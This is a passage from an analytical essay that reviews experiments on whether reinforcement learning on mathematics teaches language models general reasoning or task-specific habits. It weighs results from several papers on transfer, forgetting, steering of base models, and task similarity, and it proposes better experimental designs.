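Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation through supervised fine-tuning suppresses B as well as C in this model if the worked examples happen to use only A, even though B would have earned reward. The success rate on a new task that needs B would rise from 0.3 to 0.375 under reinforcement learning and fall to 0 under imitation. This fits the experiments, where imitating mathematics solutions lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tasks outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them.

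The theorem supports the heuristics view because it derives both transfer and forgetting from one mechanism that contains no general problem solver. But the result depends heavily on what the features describe. Mathematics will overlap with little else if the features record surface details such as equations and variable names, but number theory could overlap with planning a wedding if they record something like "several constraints must hold at once". The library could also contain a strategy as general as "split the problem into parts and check each one". With abstract features and such a strategy, the same equations would describe how training activates a general reasoning engine.

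### The same problems and two different models

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems at each step. The Qwen and Gemma scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 outside tasks. A few of those changes were tiny, but several were large. The table gives a selection, in per cent.

| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
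|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about plans and actions (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Calling a software tool (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
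| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

If models reason with a general engine, practice at mathematics should also help with planning. After such practice, Qwen gained 12 points on planning, but Gemma lost four. A defender of the general engine could reply that Gemma already had most of what Qwen was learning, because it had been through instruction training. The scores give this some support. Qwen finished below Gemma's starting score on planning and on common sense about time, and about one point above it on CoQA, where Qwen made its largest gain.

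Gemma also improved much less at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 25.9 to 28.4 per cent, while Qwen's rose from 14.3 to 33.1. If training barely strengthened Gemma's general reasoning engine, there was little improvement to carry over to other domains. That would explain why Gemma didn't gain there, but not why it lost eight points on common sense about time. The loss is easier to explain if the new training suppressed something useful.

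One of Qwen's failures shows how a habit can interfere with a task the model can do. Prompted to get five facts about axolotls with a software tool, the base model issues one correct call and stops. After mathematics training, the model issues the same correct call, then writes a request for the tool's output, simulates further interaction and repeats the call, and the grader marks it wrong. Continuing to work usually helps in a long calculation, but here it spoiled an answer that was correct after the first call.

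The experiments support the theory only weakly, because it allows scores to move in either direction. Predicting whether a task's score would rise or fall would require knowing, before seeing the scores, how much the task overlaps with the mathematics problems and which strategies each base model favoured. Cheng and colleagues make a qualitative comparison. The opposite movements count against a crude engine hypothesis in which mathematics training helps everywhere, but few people would defend that version.

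### Whether training creates abilities or selects them

The theory treats the library of strategies as fixed, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at which strategies Qwen used. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, they collected 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same main idea, without seeing which model had written them. A second model checked the descriptions and groupings.

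The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. The difference has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Eight of the base model's responses used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

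But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses (487 of 3,840) used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On another programming question, every base response compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether training created these strategies or the base model already used them occasionally. A strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts (0.95^16). For one that it uses 1 per cent of the time, the chance is 85 per cent.

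Researchers sample many answers to each problem and measure *Pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more frequent, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models did better with a few attempts, but their base models solved more problems with many. This is the best-known evidence that training selects abilities the base model already has. However, Liu and colleagues reported the same year that longer reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

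Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model, with coverage falling on one test and rising on two others. On the 2024 AIME, mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate from 16 to 33 per cent, but its coverage, the number of questions it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, fell from 27 of 30 to 25. On the 2025 AIME, coverage rose from 23 questions to 25. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and coverage from 34 to 51 per cent.

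Reweighting a fixed library can provably move coverage either way. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 1,024. If training makes the successful strategy a hundred times more frequent, success within 1,024 attempts becomes almost certain. The trained model would then solve a problem that its base model usually fails to solve in the same number of attempts, even though training had added nothing to the library.

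The AIME changes are weaker evidence than they seem. The base model had answered the two lost questions correctly only three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts, and one of the two gained questions rests on a single correct answer. Guessing can also succeed over so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Qwen's base model reached 100 per cent coverage on GPQA-Diamond, but each question there has only four options, so the result is nearly useless as a measure of the model's reasoning. Wen and colleagues have shown that judging the reasoning as well as the final answer can change such comparisons.

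Some individual questions offer better evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on mathematics and code together. One contest problem asks for a sum over all pairs from as many as 100,000 inputs. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorts the inputs first, which makes the sum fast to compute. The trained model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow. On a second problem, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74 in 1,024 attempts. With 95 per cent confidence, the base model's success rate on that problem was below about 0.29 per cent, so training raised it at least about 25-fold.

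A general engine that had become better at finding the binding constraint should have noticed the time limit in the first problem. This is a striking example of a model losing a strategy, but Cheng and colleagues picked it as an illustration, and the model's single-attempt score on the whole benchmark still rose from 20 to 32 per cent. In the lamp problem, the model may have gained a new strategy or started to use a very rare one often, and even 1,024 attempts are not enough to tell which.

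### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) also tests what training added. It leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and measures how much of a reasoning model's skill nudging the base model at the right moments can produce.

Venhoff and colleagues begin by cataloguing the reasoning model's behaviours. As the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers average these over each sentence and train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe each averaged list using a few recurring patterns. The catalogues they finally used contain only 5 to 15 patterns, so each pattern has to capture a common kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. When they retrained one autoencoder with different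 random starting points, about 93 per cent of the patterns reappeared.

Next, the researchers try to produce each behaviour in the base model with a *steering vector*, a direction added to the model's activations. They run the reasoning model's text through the base model and find where the two models would have chosen different next tokens. For each behaviour, they adjust a vector until adding it makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small extra network sets how strongly to apply the vector.

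The final step combines the two models. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Steering occurs only where the two models would produce different tokens. The reasoning model's activations then determine which behaviour is needed, and the corresponding vector steers the base model towards it. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this affects roughly 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

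The hybrid is judged by how much of the gap between the base model's score and the reasoning model's score it closes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one seven-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5 per cent, its reasoning model 93.4 and the hybrid 90.7. The hybrid therefore closed 19.2 of the 21.9 points, or about 88 per cent of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, had learned by reinforcement learning alone. Four had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, had learned by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the reinforcement-learning group and 11 per cent for the other five, or about 8.5 per cent on average without QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude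 that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones.

The controls suggest that the choice of behaviour matters. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77 per cent, but choosing a behaviour at random cut recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

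Recovery was lower than average on harder problems. On the two sets of competition-style questions, it was between 49 and 60 per cent for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning pairs, so about half of what training had added to these larger models is unaccounted for. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figures for imitation could mean either that imitation created new mechanisms or that the method failed to find the right vectors.

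In other work on steering, Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of a base Llama model that triggers backtracking when added to the reasoning model trained from that base model, but not when added to the base model itself. The base model seems to have already contained the representation, which training then connected to the behaviour. The reasoning model had learned by imitation, so the result fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that imitation changes the model's mechanisms themselves. A second study by Ward and colleagues recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance with an adapter that changes the parameters only very slightly.

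### An engine that was already there

These results suggest that reinforcement learning selects abilities rather than creating them, at least on mathematics. Whether those abilities amount to an engine is a separate question, so the results are not evidence for shared heuristics, even though Venhoff and colleagues use the word "heuristics" for the part that training adds.

Pretraining could have built the general reasoning engine. Its text includes proofs, repair manuals, legal arguments and people talking through their plans, and a general procedure for solving problems would help a network predict all of it. Reinforcement learning might then teach the model to use this procedure without being steered. If so, steering the base model at the right moments should recover most of the gain, as it did. But that result is about as likely if pretraining instead gave the model many separate habits,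 so it does little to distinguish the two explanations.

The results count against the stronger claim that current reinforcement learning builds a reasoning engine that the base model lacked. If it did, a base model with a few steering vectors should fall well short of the reasoning model. Half of the gap remains on difficult problems in the larger models, and this is harder to interpret because either new mechanisms or imprecise steering could explain it.

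It is also unclear which part of the hybrid supplies the intelligence. In Venhoff and colleagues' set-up, a complete reasoning model that has read the whole problem so far decides when to check a step, when to give up and when to split off a subproblem. Making those decisions is a large part of what Wentworth's general-purpose search would have to do. Calling them "timing" understates them and doesn't show that they follow a few simple rules, just as conducting isn't shown to be simple by the fact that a conductor adds only timing and emphasis to an orchestra that already knows how to play.

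### Taking the timing to another subject

The experiments all tested the timing on mathematics, the subject in which the reasoning models had learned it. Venhoff and colleagues explain that their catalogues lean towards mathematical reasoning and often contain patterns specific to numerical calculation, which makes other subjects hard to test. Yet the two hypotheses lead to different predictions for those other subjects. If training on mathematics taught the models a general sense of when to check and when to backtrack, that sense should also help with planning or debugging, but if it taught them to check after a line of algebra, their timing should be wrong wherever there is no algebra.

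A direct test would check whether timing learned on mathematics works in another subject without further training. The experimenter would train a small classifier, using only mathematics problems, to predict from the base model's activations which behaviour the reasoning model would use next. They would then freeze the classifier and use its predictions to steer the base model on another subject. The steering vectors should come from the new subject, because otherwise a failure could result from poor vectors rather than poor timing. A second classifier, trained on the new subject, would show how well the method can do there, and random timing would provide a lower baseline.

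The new subject must be one where mathematics training clearly helped, because otherwise there is no gap to recover. Qwen's gain of 0.9 points on HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare questions, is too small, but its rise from 54.3 to 66.1 on planning questions is large enough. In an invented example, the classifier trained on planning lifts the base model to 63 per cent, which recovers 74 per cent of the gap. If the frozen mathematics classifier reached 62, it would recover 65 per cent, and most of the timing would have carried over. If it reached only 56, it would recover 14 per cent, and the timing would look specific to mathematics.

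The engine hypothesis predicts a result near the first figure, while the shared-heuristics hypothesis predicts one nearer the second, unless planning questions closely resemble mathematics. Running the same frozen classifier on code, then planning, then medical advice would help address that exception, because the shared-heuristics hypothesis predicts that recovery will fall as the subject gets further from mathematics.

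## Whether gains depend on how alike the tasks are

If training strengthens habits, it should help more the more closely a task resembles the training problems. If training produces a general reasoning engine, it should help on any task that is difficult because of the reasoning, whatever the subject. Most published experiments can't distinguish these predictions, because the tasks that look least like mathematics also tend to need the least reasoning.

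### What each view predicts

A model can get a question wrong because it reasons badly or because it doesn't know a fact, and better reasoning only fixes errors of reasoning. If training removes the same fraction of these errors in every subject, as the engine hypothesis implies, then

gain = fraction removed × share of errors due to reasoning × error rate before training

In a hypothetical example, training removes 30 per cent of a model's reasoning errors on both planning and medical questions. Before training, the model got 50 per cent of planning questions wrong, and 80 per cent of those errors came from bad reasoning, so its planning score rises by 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 = 12 percentage points. It also got 60 per cent of medical questions wrong, but only 10 per cent of those errors came from bad reasoning, so its medical score rises by 1.8 points. Training that improves a general reasoning engine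 could therefore leave a medical exam score almost unchanged.

On the shared-heuristics view, the fraction of reasoning errors that training removes depends on how alike the tasks are. If planning has little in common with mathematics, training on mathematics might remove only 6 per cent of the reasoning errors in planning, for a gain of 2.4 points. Where a mathematical habit is wrong for the new task, the model will make errors it didn't make before.

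| Task, after training on mathematics | Engine | Shared heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program for a contest problem | Gain | Gain |
| Deciding an insurance claim, with the full policy supplied | Gain | Little change |
| Answering a word problem that leaves out a number it needs | Gain, because better reasoning exposes the gap | Loss, because the model has practised always finding an answer |
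| Naming the drug that treats a disease | Little change | Little change |

Testing models on the insurance claim and the faulty word problem would tell the two views apart. Most experiments instead test programming, where both views predict a gain, or factual questions, where both predict very little gain.

### One Qwen model trained on mathematics

The best-known evidence for transfer still comes from the model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. It was one of three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, all trained on the same set of about 47,000 problems. The other two were trained to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one using solutions generated with long reasoning switched on and the other using solutions generated with it off. The table gives the scores in per cent and omits the copy trained on solutions generated with long reasoning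 off. The last column shows the reinforcement-learning copy's gain as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Benchmark | Base | Imitation (long) | Reinforcement learning | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 328 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 309 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 45 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 21 |
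| *Other reasoning* | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 35 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 511 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 7 |
| *Non-reasoning* | | | | |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 182 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 1 |
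| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 14 |

To put transfer on one scale, Huan and colleagues defined a *Transferability Index*. It averages the relative gains within a group of benchmarks and compares the result with mathematics:

ΔR(group) = average over the group of (trained score − base score) / base score

index = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

If mathematics scores improved, an index of 100 means that scores in the group rose by the same proportion, and a negative index means that they fell on average.

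For the reinforcement-learning copy, the average relative gain is 176 per cent in mathematics and 148 per cent on the other reasoning tests, so the index is about 84. (The paper reports 79.6, which doesn't match its own scores.) Nearly all of this comes from ACPBench. Without it, the index is about 15.

The base model's ACPBench score of 10.7 per cent also looks wrong. The questions are multiple choice, so guessing would score higher unless each question had at least ten options. Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model and measured 54.3 per cent. After training on mathematics, the two teams' models scored almost the same, 65.4 and 66.1. It seems likely that the base model in the first experiment often failed to give its answer in a form the marking program could read, and that training fixed this.

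Dropping only ACPBench is a little unfair, though, because low starting scores also inflate the gains in mathematics. Dropping every benchmark on which the base model scored below 15 per cent removes both AIME tests too, and the index rises back to 79. An index that can be 84, 15 or 79 for the same model is not much use as a measure of transfer. The index can also rise when a model improves less at mathematics, because the formula divides by that improvement. The copy that imitated short solutions hardly improved at mathematics, which is mostly why it has the highest index of the three, 741.5.

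Percentage points are a safer measure than the index. Reinforcement learning raised the four mathematics scores by an average of 26 points. Excluding ACPBench and CoQA, where the base model started very low, the average gain was 9.5 points on the other reasoning tests and 4 points on the non-reasoning tests. All eight scores outside mathematics rose, so Huan and colleagues are right about the direction when they claim that models trained this way "generalize well across domains", but the large index greatly overstates how much a typical task gained.

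The decline in gains from 26 points to 9.5 to 4 fits both shared heuristics and a general engine, because the groups' names suggest that they also differ in how much reasoning they need. A general engine would also produce a gain about as small as the 2.6 points on healthcare questions if the model mostly lacked medical facts.

Even the sizes of the gains are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues repeated Huan and colleagues' training, but for 200 steps instead of 140. The science score rose by 5 points, compared with 15 in the original experiment, and the score for following exact instructions fell by almost 7 points instead of rising by one. These differences between two runs of nearly the same experiment are as large as many of the effects in dispute.

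The imitation results show how misplaced habits can do harm. When asked to write a resignation email, the model that had imitated long reasoning gave new prominence to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a difficult calculation. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning built an engine and imitation built habits. In the 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues attribute transfer to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and report that it helps whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. A model that learns from its own answers stays close to its earlier behaviour, so it is less likely to lose abilities it already had.

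Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, broke the gains down by skill, testing the same trained models on questions that isolate one skill each, such as calculating, listing every case or spotting an error. Reinforcement learning preserved a more even balance of skills than imitation did, but improvements outside mathematics were still limited. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training a smaller Qwen model on mathematics raised its mathematics average by 8.2 points and lowered its average on chat and instruction-following by one point. Neither chat nor instruction-following depends heavily on reasoning, so the loss is weak evidence against a general reasoning engine.

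### Eighteen released models

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about transfer. It compared 18 publicly released models with the models their developers had started from, using 16 benchmarks. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points inside the domain of the training data and lowered it by 3.19 points outside.

The average gain inside the training domain comes from two Absolute Zero Reasoner models, which gained 30 and 25 points. The other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points there. Eight of the 18 got worse in their training domain, so it is hard to learn from them how a skill spreads to other tasks. A more robust result is that 13 of the 18 did relatively better inside their training domain than outside it, although five of the 18 share a base model.

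Hu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They trained three copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points outside it. The base model had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so, like Gemma, it may have had little general skill left to gain.

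Another run gives that explanation some support. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not had such training, gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points outside it. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between the two changes is about five points for both models, and conclude that weak generalisation is inherent to the training. The gap is evidence that task similarity matters. But one model gained outside mathematics and the other lost, so something besides similarity also affects the outcome.

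### Structured and unstructured domains

Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code *structured* because solutions follow definite logical steps and need precise syntax. Their *unstructured* domain consists of medical, legal and financial questions and checking claims against tables. These tasks have no fixed sequence of steps and require background knowledge, interpretation and some tolerance for ambiguity.

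The released models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the unstructured questions. Both views can explain this, because legal and medical questions are unlike mathematics and also depend heavily on facts.

In the reverse direction, models trained on unstructured material gained 21.40 points on mathematics and 12.16 on code. In the controlled experiment, the copy trained on unstructured questions improved significantly at mathematics and stayed about level on code, but got significantly worse on the unstructured benchmarks. Its average reward rose by 71 per cent during training, so it had learned to answer its training questions.

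Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the ingredients of structured reasoning, plus others. This is possible, but the engine hypothesis has a simpler explanation. If mathematics scores depend mostly on reasoning and legal scores mostly on knowledge, any training that improves general reasoning will show up mainly in mathematics. Simple likeness can't explain a one-way effect, because law is exactly as unlike mathematics as mathematics is unlike law. (The overlap in the theory of Cheng and colleagues can differ by direction, so a more flexible heuristics account could cope.)

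The asymmetry therefore slightly favours an engine. Only four of the 18 released models had trained on anything other than mathematics and code, and the controlled experiment used one small model. An engine also doesn't explain why the model got worse in its own domain. Results from other experiments are mixed on the general pattern. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on chat prompts improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but in *CARE-RL*, training on chat lowered the mathematics average from 53.5 to 51.6.

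### Transfer between kinds of puzzle

Puzzles avoid some of the trouble with factual knowledge, since most supply everything the solver needs. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *Reasoning Gym*, a set of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained each copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Performance improved in 13 of the 16 results.

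| Tested on | Change in score, by training category |
|---|---|
| Algebra | Algorithms +29.1, games +21.8 |
| Geometry | Algorithms +22.3, games +6.0 |
| Arithmetic | Algebra +16.6, algorithms +15.6 |
| Cognition | Logic +13.3, games +13.1 |
| Graphs | Logic +9.1, games +2.7 |
| Algorithms | Algebra +7.2, logic +2.9 |
| Games | Algebra +0.8, logic −0.8 |
| ARC (visual patterns written as text) | Algebra −2.3, games −2.2 |

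These results are awkward for a simple likeness account. Training on games raised the score on an unseen game only from 0 to 3.3 per cent, but raised algebra by 21.8 points. The largest gain on an unseen puzzle from the *same* category as the training was 11.7 points, well below the 29.1 that algebra gained from training on algorithms. (The two experiments used different test puzzles, so the comparison is rough.)

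The gains also depend much more on the test category than on the training category. Arithmetic scores rose by about 16 points after training on either algebra or algorithms, and cognition scores by about 13 after training on either logic or games. The test category accounts for 86 per cent of the variation among the 16 results. If the results were random numbers arranged in eight pairs, the pairing would account for about 47 per cent on average. If similarity between tasks were the main cause of the gains, changing the training category should have affected them more.

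A general reasoning engine would produce this pattern if some categories depend more on reasoning than others, but so would learning to format answers properly. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a reward of up to 0.2 for correct formatting on top of 1.0 for a correct answer, and rewards rose sharply early in training as the models learned the format. The published scores count only correct answers, but the scoring program has to find an answer before it can mark it. If the untrained model was losing marks in algebra because of poor formatting, training on any category could have recovered them.

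### Six negotiation games

The effect of task similarity is clearest in negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of six negotiation games each, then tested every copy on all six. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the players haggle over a single price. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo they divide up items, in Job Interview they settle five terms of employment, and in Calendar they agree on a meeting time. Scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, with the game each copy was trained on in italics.

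| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | *+0.265* | +0.317 | −0.019 | +0.018 | −0.032 | −0.035 |
| Marketplace | +0.184 | *+0.664* | −0.025 | −0.012 | −0.108 | −0.033 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | −0.036 | −0.024 | *+0.073* | +0.015 | +0.002 | +0.069 |
| CaSiNo | −0.009 | −0.006 | +0.014 | *+0.027* | −0.016 | +0.030 |
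| Job Interview | +0.010 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.035 | *+0.115* | +0.072 |
| Calendar | −0.151 | −0.002 | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.168 | *+0.239* |

The two largest transfers were between the two price games. Excluding those, performance on games outside training fell by an average of 0.013. All six games require a player to work out what the other side wants and when to give way, so a general reasoning engine that had become better at this should have helped on more of them. But 17 of the 30 transfers were losses, and training on Calendar made performance on Craigslist and Job Interview much worse. These results are among the hardest in this area to explain with a general engine.

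The price games also have a habit in common. A good buyer opens with an offer below the price they hope to pay, which leaves room to negotiate. The model did this in 3 per cent of its openings as a buyer before training and 78 per cent after.

But the model may have learned much of this by imitation. Reinforcement learning alone failed on Craigslist because the untrained model hardly ever tried a low opening offer, so Hua and colleagues first had it imitate examples for both price games. Imitating Craigslist examples raised the average over all six games from 0.389 to 0.460, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.474, so most of the benefit of Craigslist training seems to have come from imitation.

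The other pair of similar games, Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, is much weaker evidence that gains depend on how alike the tasks are. Training on either game improved results on the other by only about 0.015, which is within the noise. Training on Deal-or-No-Deal improved results on Calendar, a quite different game, by more than four times as much.

### Who measured likeness, and when

It is easy to find a resemblance between any two tasks after seeing that they helped each other. Algebra and algorithms both involve following a procedure, but if games had helped algebra more, one could say that games and algebra both involve satisfying constraints. Stojanovski and colleagues explain their largest gains in roughly this way. Hua and colleagues' grouping is more reliable because they sorted their games by the rules of play, which don't depend on the scores. However, their sorting only labels pairs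 as similar or different, and one of the two similar pairs showed barely any transfer.

Hu and colleagues took their division into domains from earlier work, and later measured the likeness between them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 sampled tasks, and another model labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, carrying out an operation, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the *Jeffreys divergence*,

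J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. Identical mixes give 0. If one subject were half planning and half calculation, and another 70 per cent planning and 30 per cent calculation, the divergence would be 0.17.

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the unstructured domain, and 0.69 between code and the unstructured domain. These distances fit some results, since the copy trained on unstructured questions improved at mathematics, the nearer subject, but not at code. However, mathematics training hurt the unstructured scores, and a symmetric measure can't predict opposite effects in the two directions. The measure also came too late to count as a prediction, because it relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, three months after the paper first appeared.

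Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper test in *RISED*. They trained a model to shop on a simulated website and tracked its scores in three other environments, which involved databases, household tasks and phone-style apps. At 19 points during training, a language model labelled the trained model's behaviour in each environment using a fixed list of 82 patterns, such as revising a plan after a failure. The more closely behaviour in an environment matched behaviour in shopping, the more the score there had improved, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). A more common measure, the similarity between the parameter updates that the tasks called for, had a correlation of only 0.18 with improvement.

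There are three reasons to be cautious about this figure. The 57 data points come from only three outside environments, which the researchers measured repeatedly. They also measured likeness on the model while it was being trained, so training could have changed the likeness and the score together. Finally, the result depended on the choice of labels. When Wang and colleagues counted only desirable behaviours, the correlation was −0.52, so environments with more similar behaviour had improved less. It made sense for them to use the version that worked best, since they wanted a tool for choosing training data, but a test of the two hypotheses would have to settle on one version beforehand.

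### A test that fixes likeness in advance

A better experiment would begin with perhaps 40 tasks outside mathematics whose answers a program can check. Before any training, the researchers would give each task two scores. The first would measure how closely the task resembles the training problems. To get this score, they would have the base model attempt the task and the training problems, and a judge that doesn't know which answers were correct would label the steps in each attempt. The researchers would already have published the list of labels and the formula for turning them into a score.

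The second score measures how much the task depends on reasoning. The researchers take the questions that the base model got wrong and ask them again with all the relevant facts supplied. They count any remaining errors as reasoning errors. Because both scores were fixed in advance, neither side could explain away a disappointing result.

The researchers would then choose tasks so that the two scores are unrelated. Suppose all 40 tasks depend heavily on reasoning and leave similar room for improvement, but 20 are much like mathematics and 20 are not. After training on mathematics, an engine should produce average gains of, say, 10 points in the first group and 9 in the second, while habits might produce gains of 10 and 1. If gains on individual tasks vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 1.9, so the researchers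 could easily tell these outcomes apart. Gains of 10 and 5 would suggest that training both improves an engine and teaches habits.

A few trap problems, such as word problems with a missing number, would show whether mathematical habits hurt performance where they don't apply. The experiment also needs a control model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly, so that the researchers can subtract the effect of formatting. They should also repeat the experiment on at least one base model outside the Qwen family and remeasure the likeness scores for it, because two models may approach the same task in different ways.

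## Transfer to tasks whose answers cannot be checked

A program can score a puzzle or a price negotiation, but not much of what people ask language models to do. Suppose a tenant wants a letter that will get a landlord to repair the heating. If training on mathematics improved a general reasoning engine, the model should also write a better letter. It should work out that this landlord will respond more to a legal deadline than to a complaint about the cold, and notice that the draft gives no date. If training strengthened shared heuristics, the model should calculate the rent rebate correctly, because that part resembles a word problem, but write the rest of the letter no better than before. The same predictions apply to argument, planning and judgement.

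Defenders of the engine view can argue that a low score on a task without an answer key doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning. Researchers usually score such tasks by asking people or another model which of two responses they prefer, and those judges may like a warm opening and tidy headings. A model trained only to give boxed numerical answers might work out the best possible letter and then write it as four blunt lines, because nobody gave it the goal of pleasing the judge. This argument is fair, since an engine takes its goal as an input, but it can excuse almost any failure on an open-ended task. It is much weaker when the prompt states exactly what counts as success and later events decide the score, as in forecasting.

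### One recipe, with prompts and rewards varied separately

Training on mathematics usually differs from training on chat in both the prompts and the way answers are rewarded. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the two separately. Every run in their main comparison started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier that checks the final answer or from a reward model that scores responses without being given the correct answer.

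AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure conversational ability by how often a judge model picks the trained model's response over one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval also corrects for response length. All scores are percentages.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
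| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training produced 93 per cent of mathematics training's gain on MATH500 and 98 per cent of its gain on code, although only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training had a clearer lead on the AIME competition problems, where it raised the score from 7.7 to 14.3 per cent and chat training raised it to 11.7 per cent. In the other direction, mathematics training produced only 45 per cent of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval, but 71 per cent of its gain on Arena-Hard.

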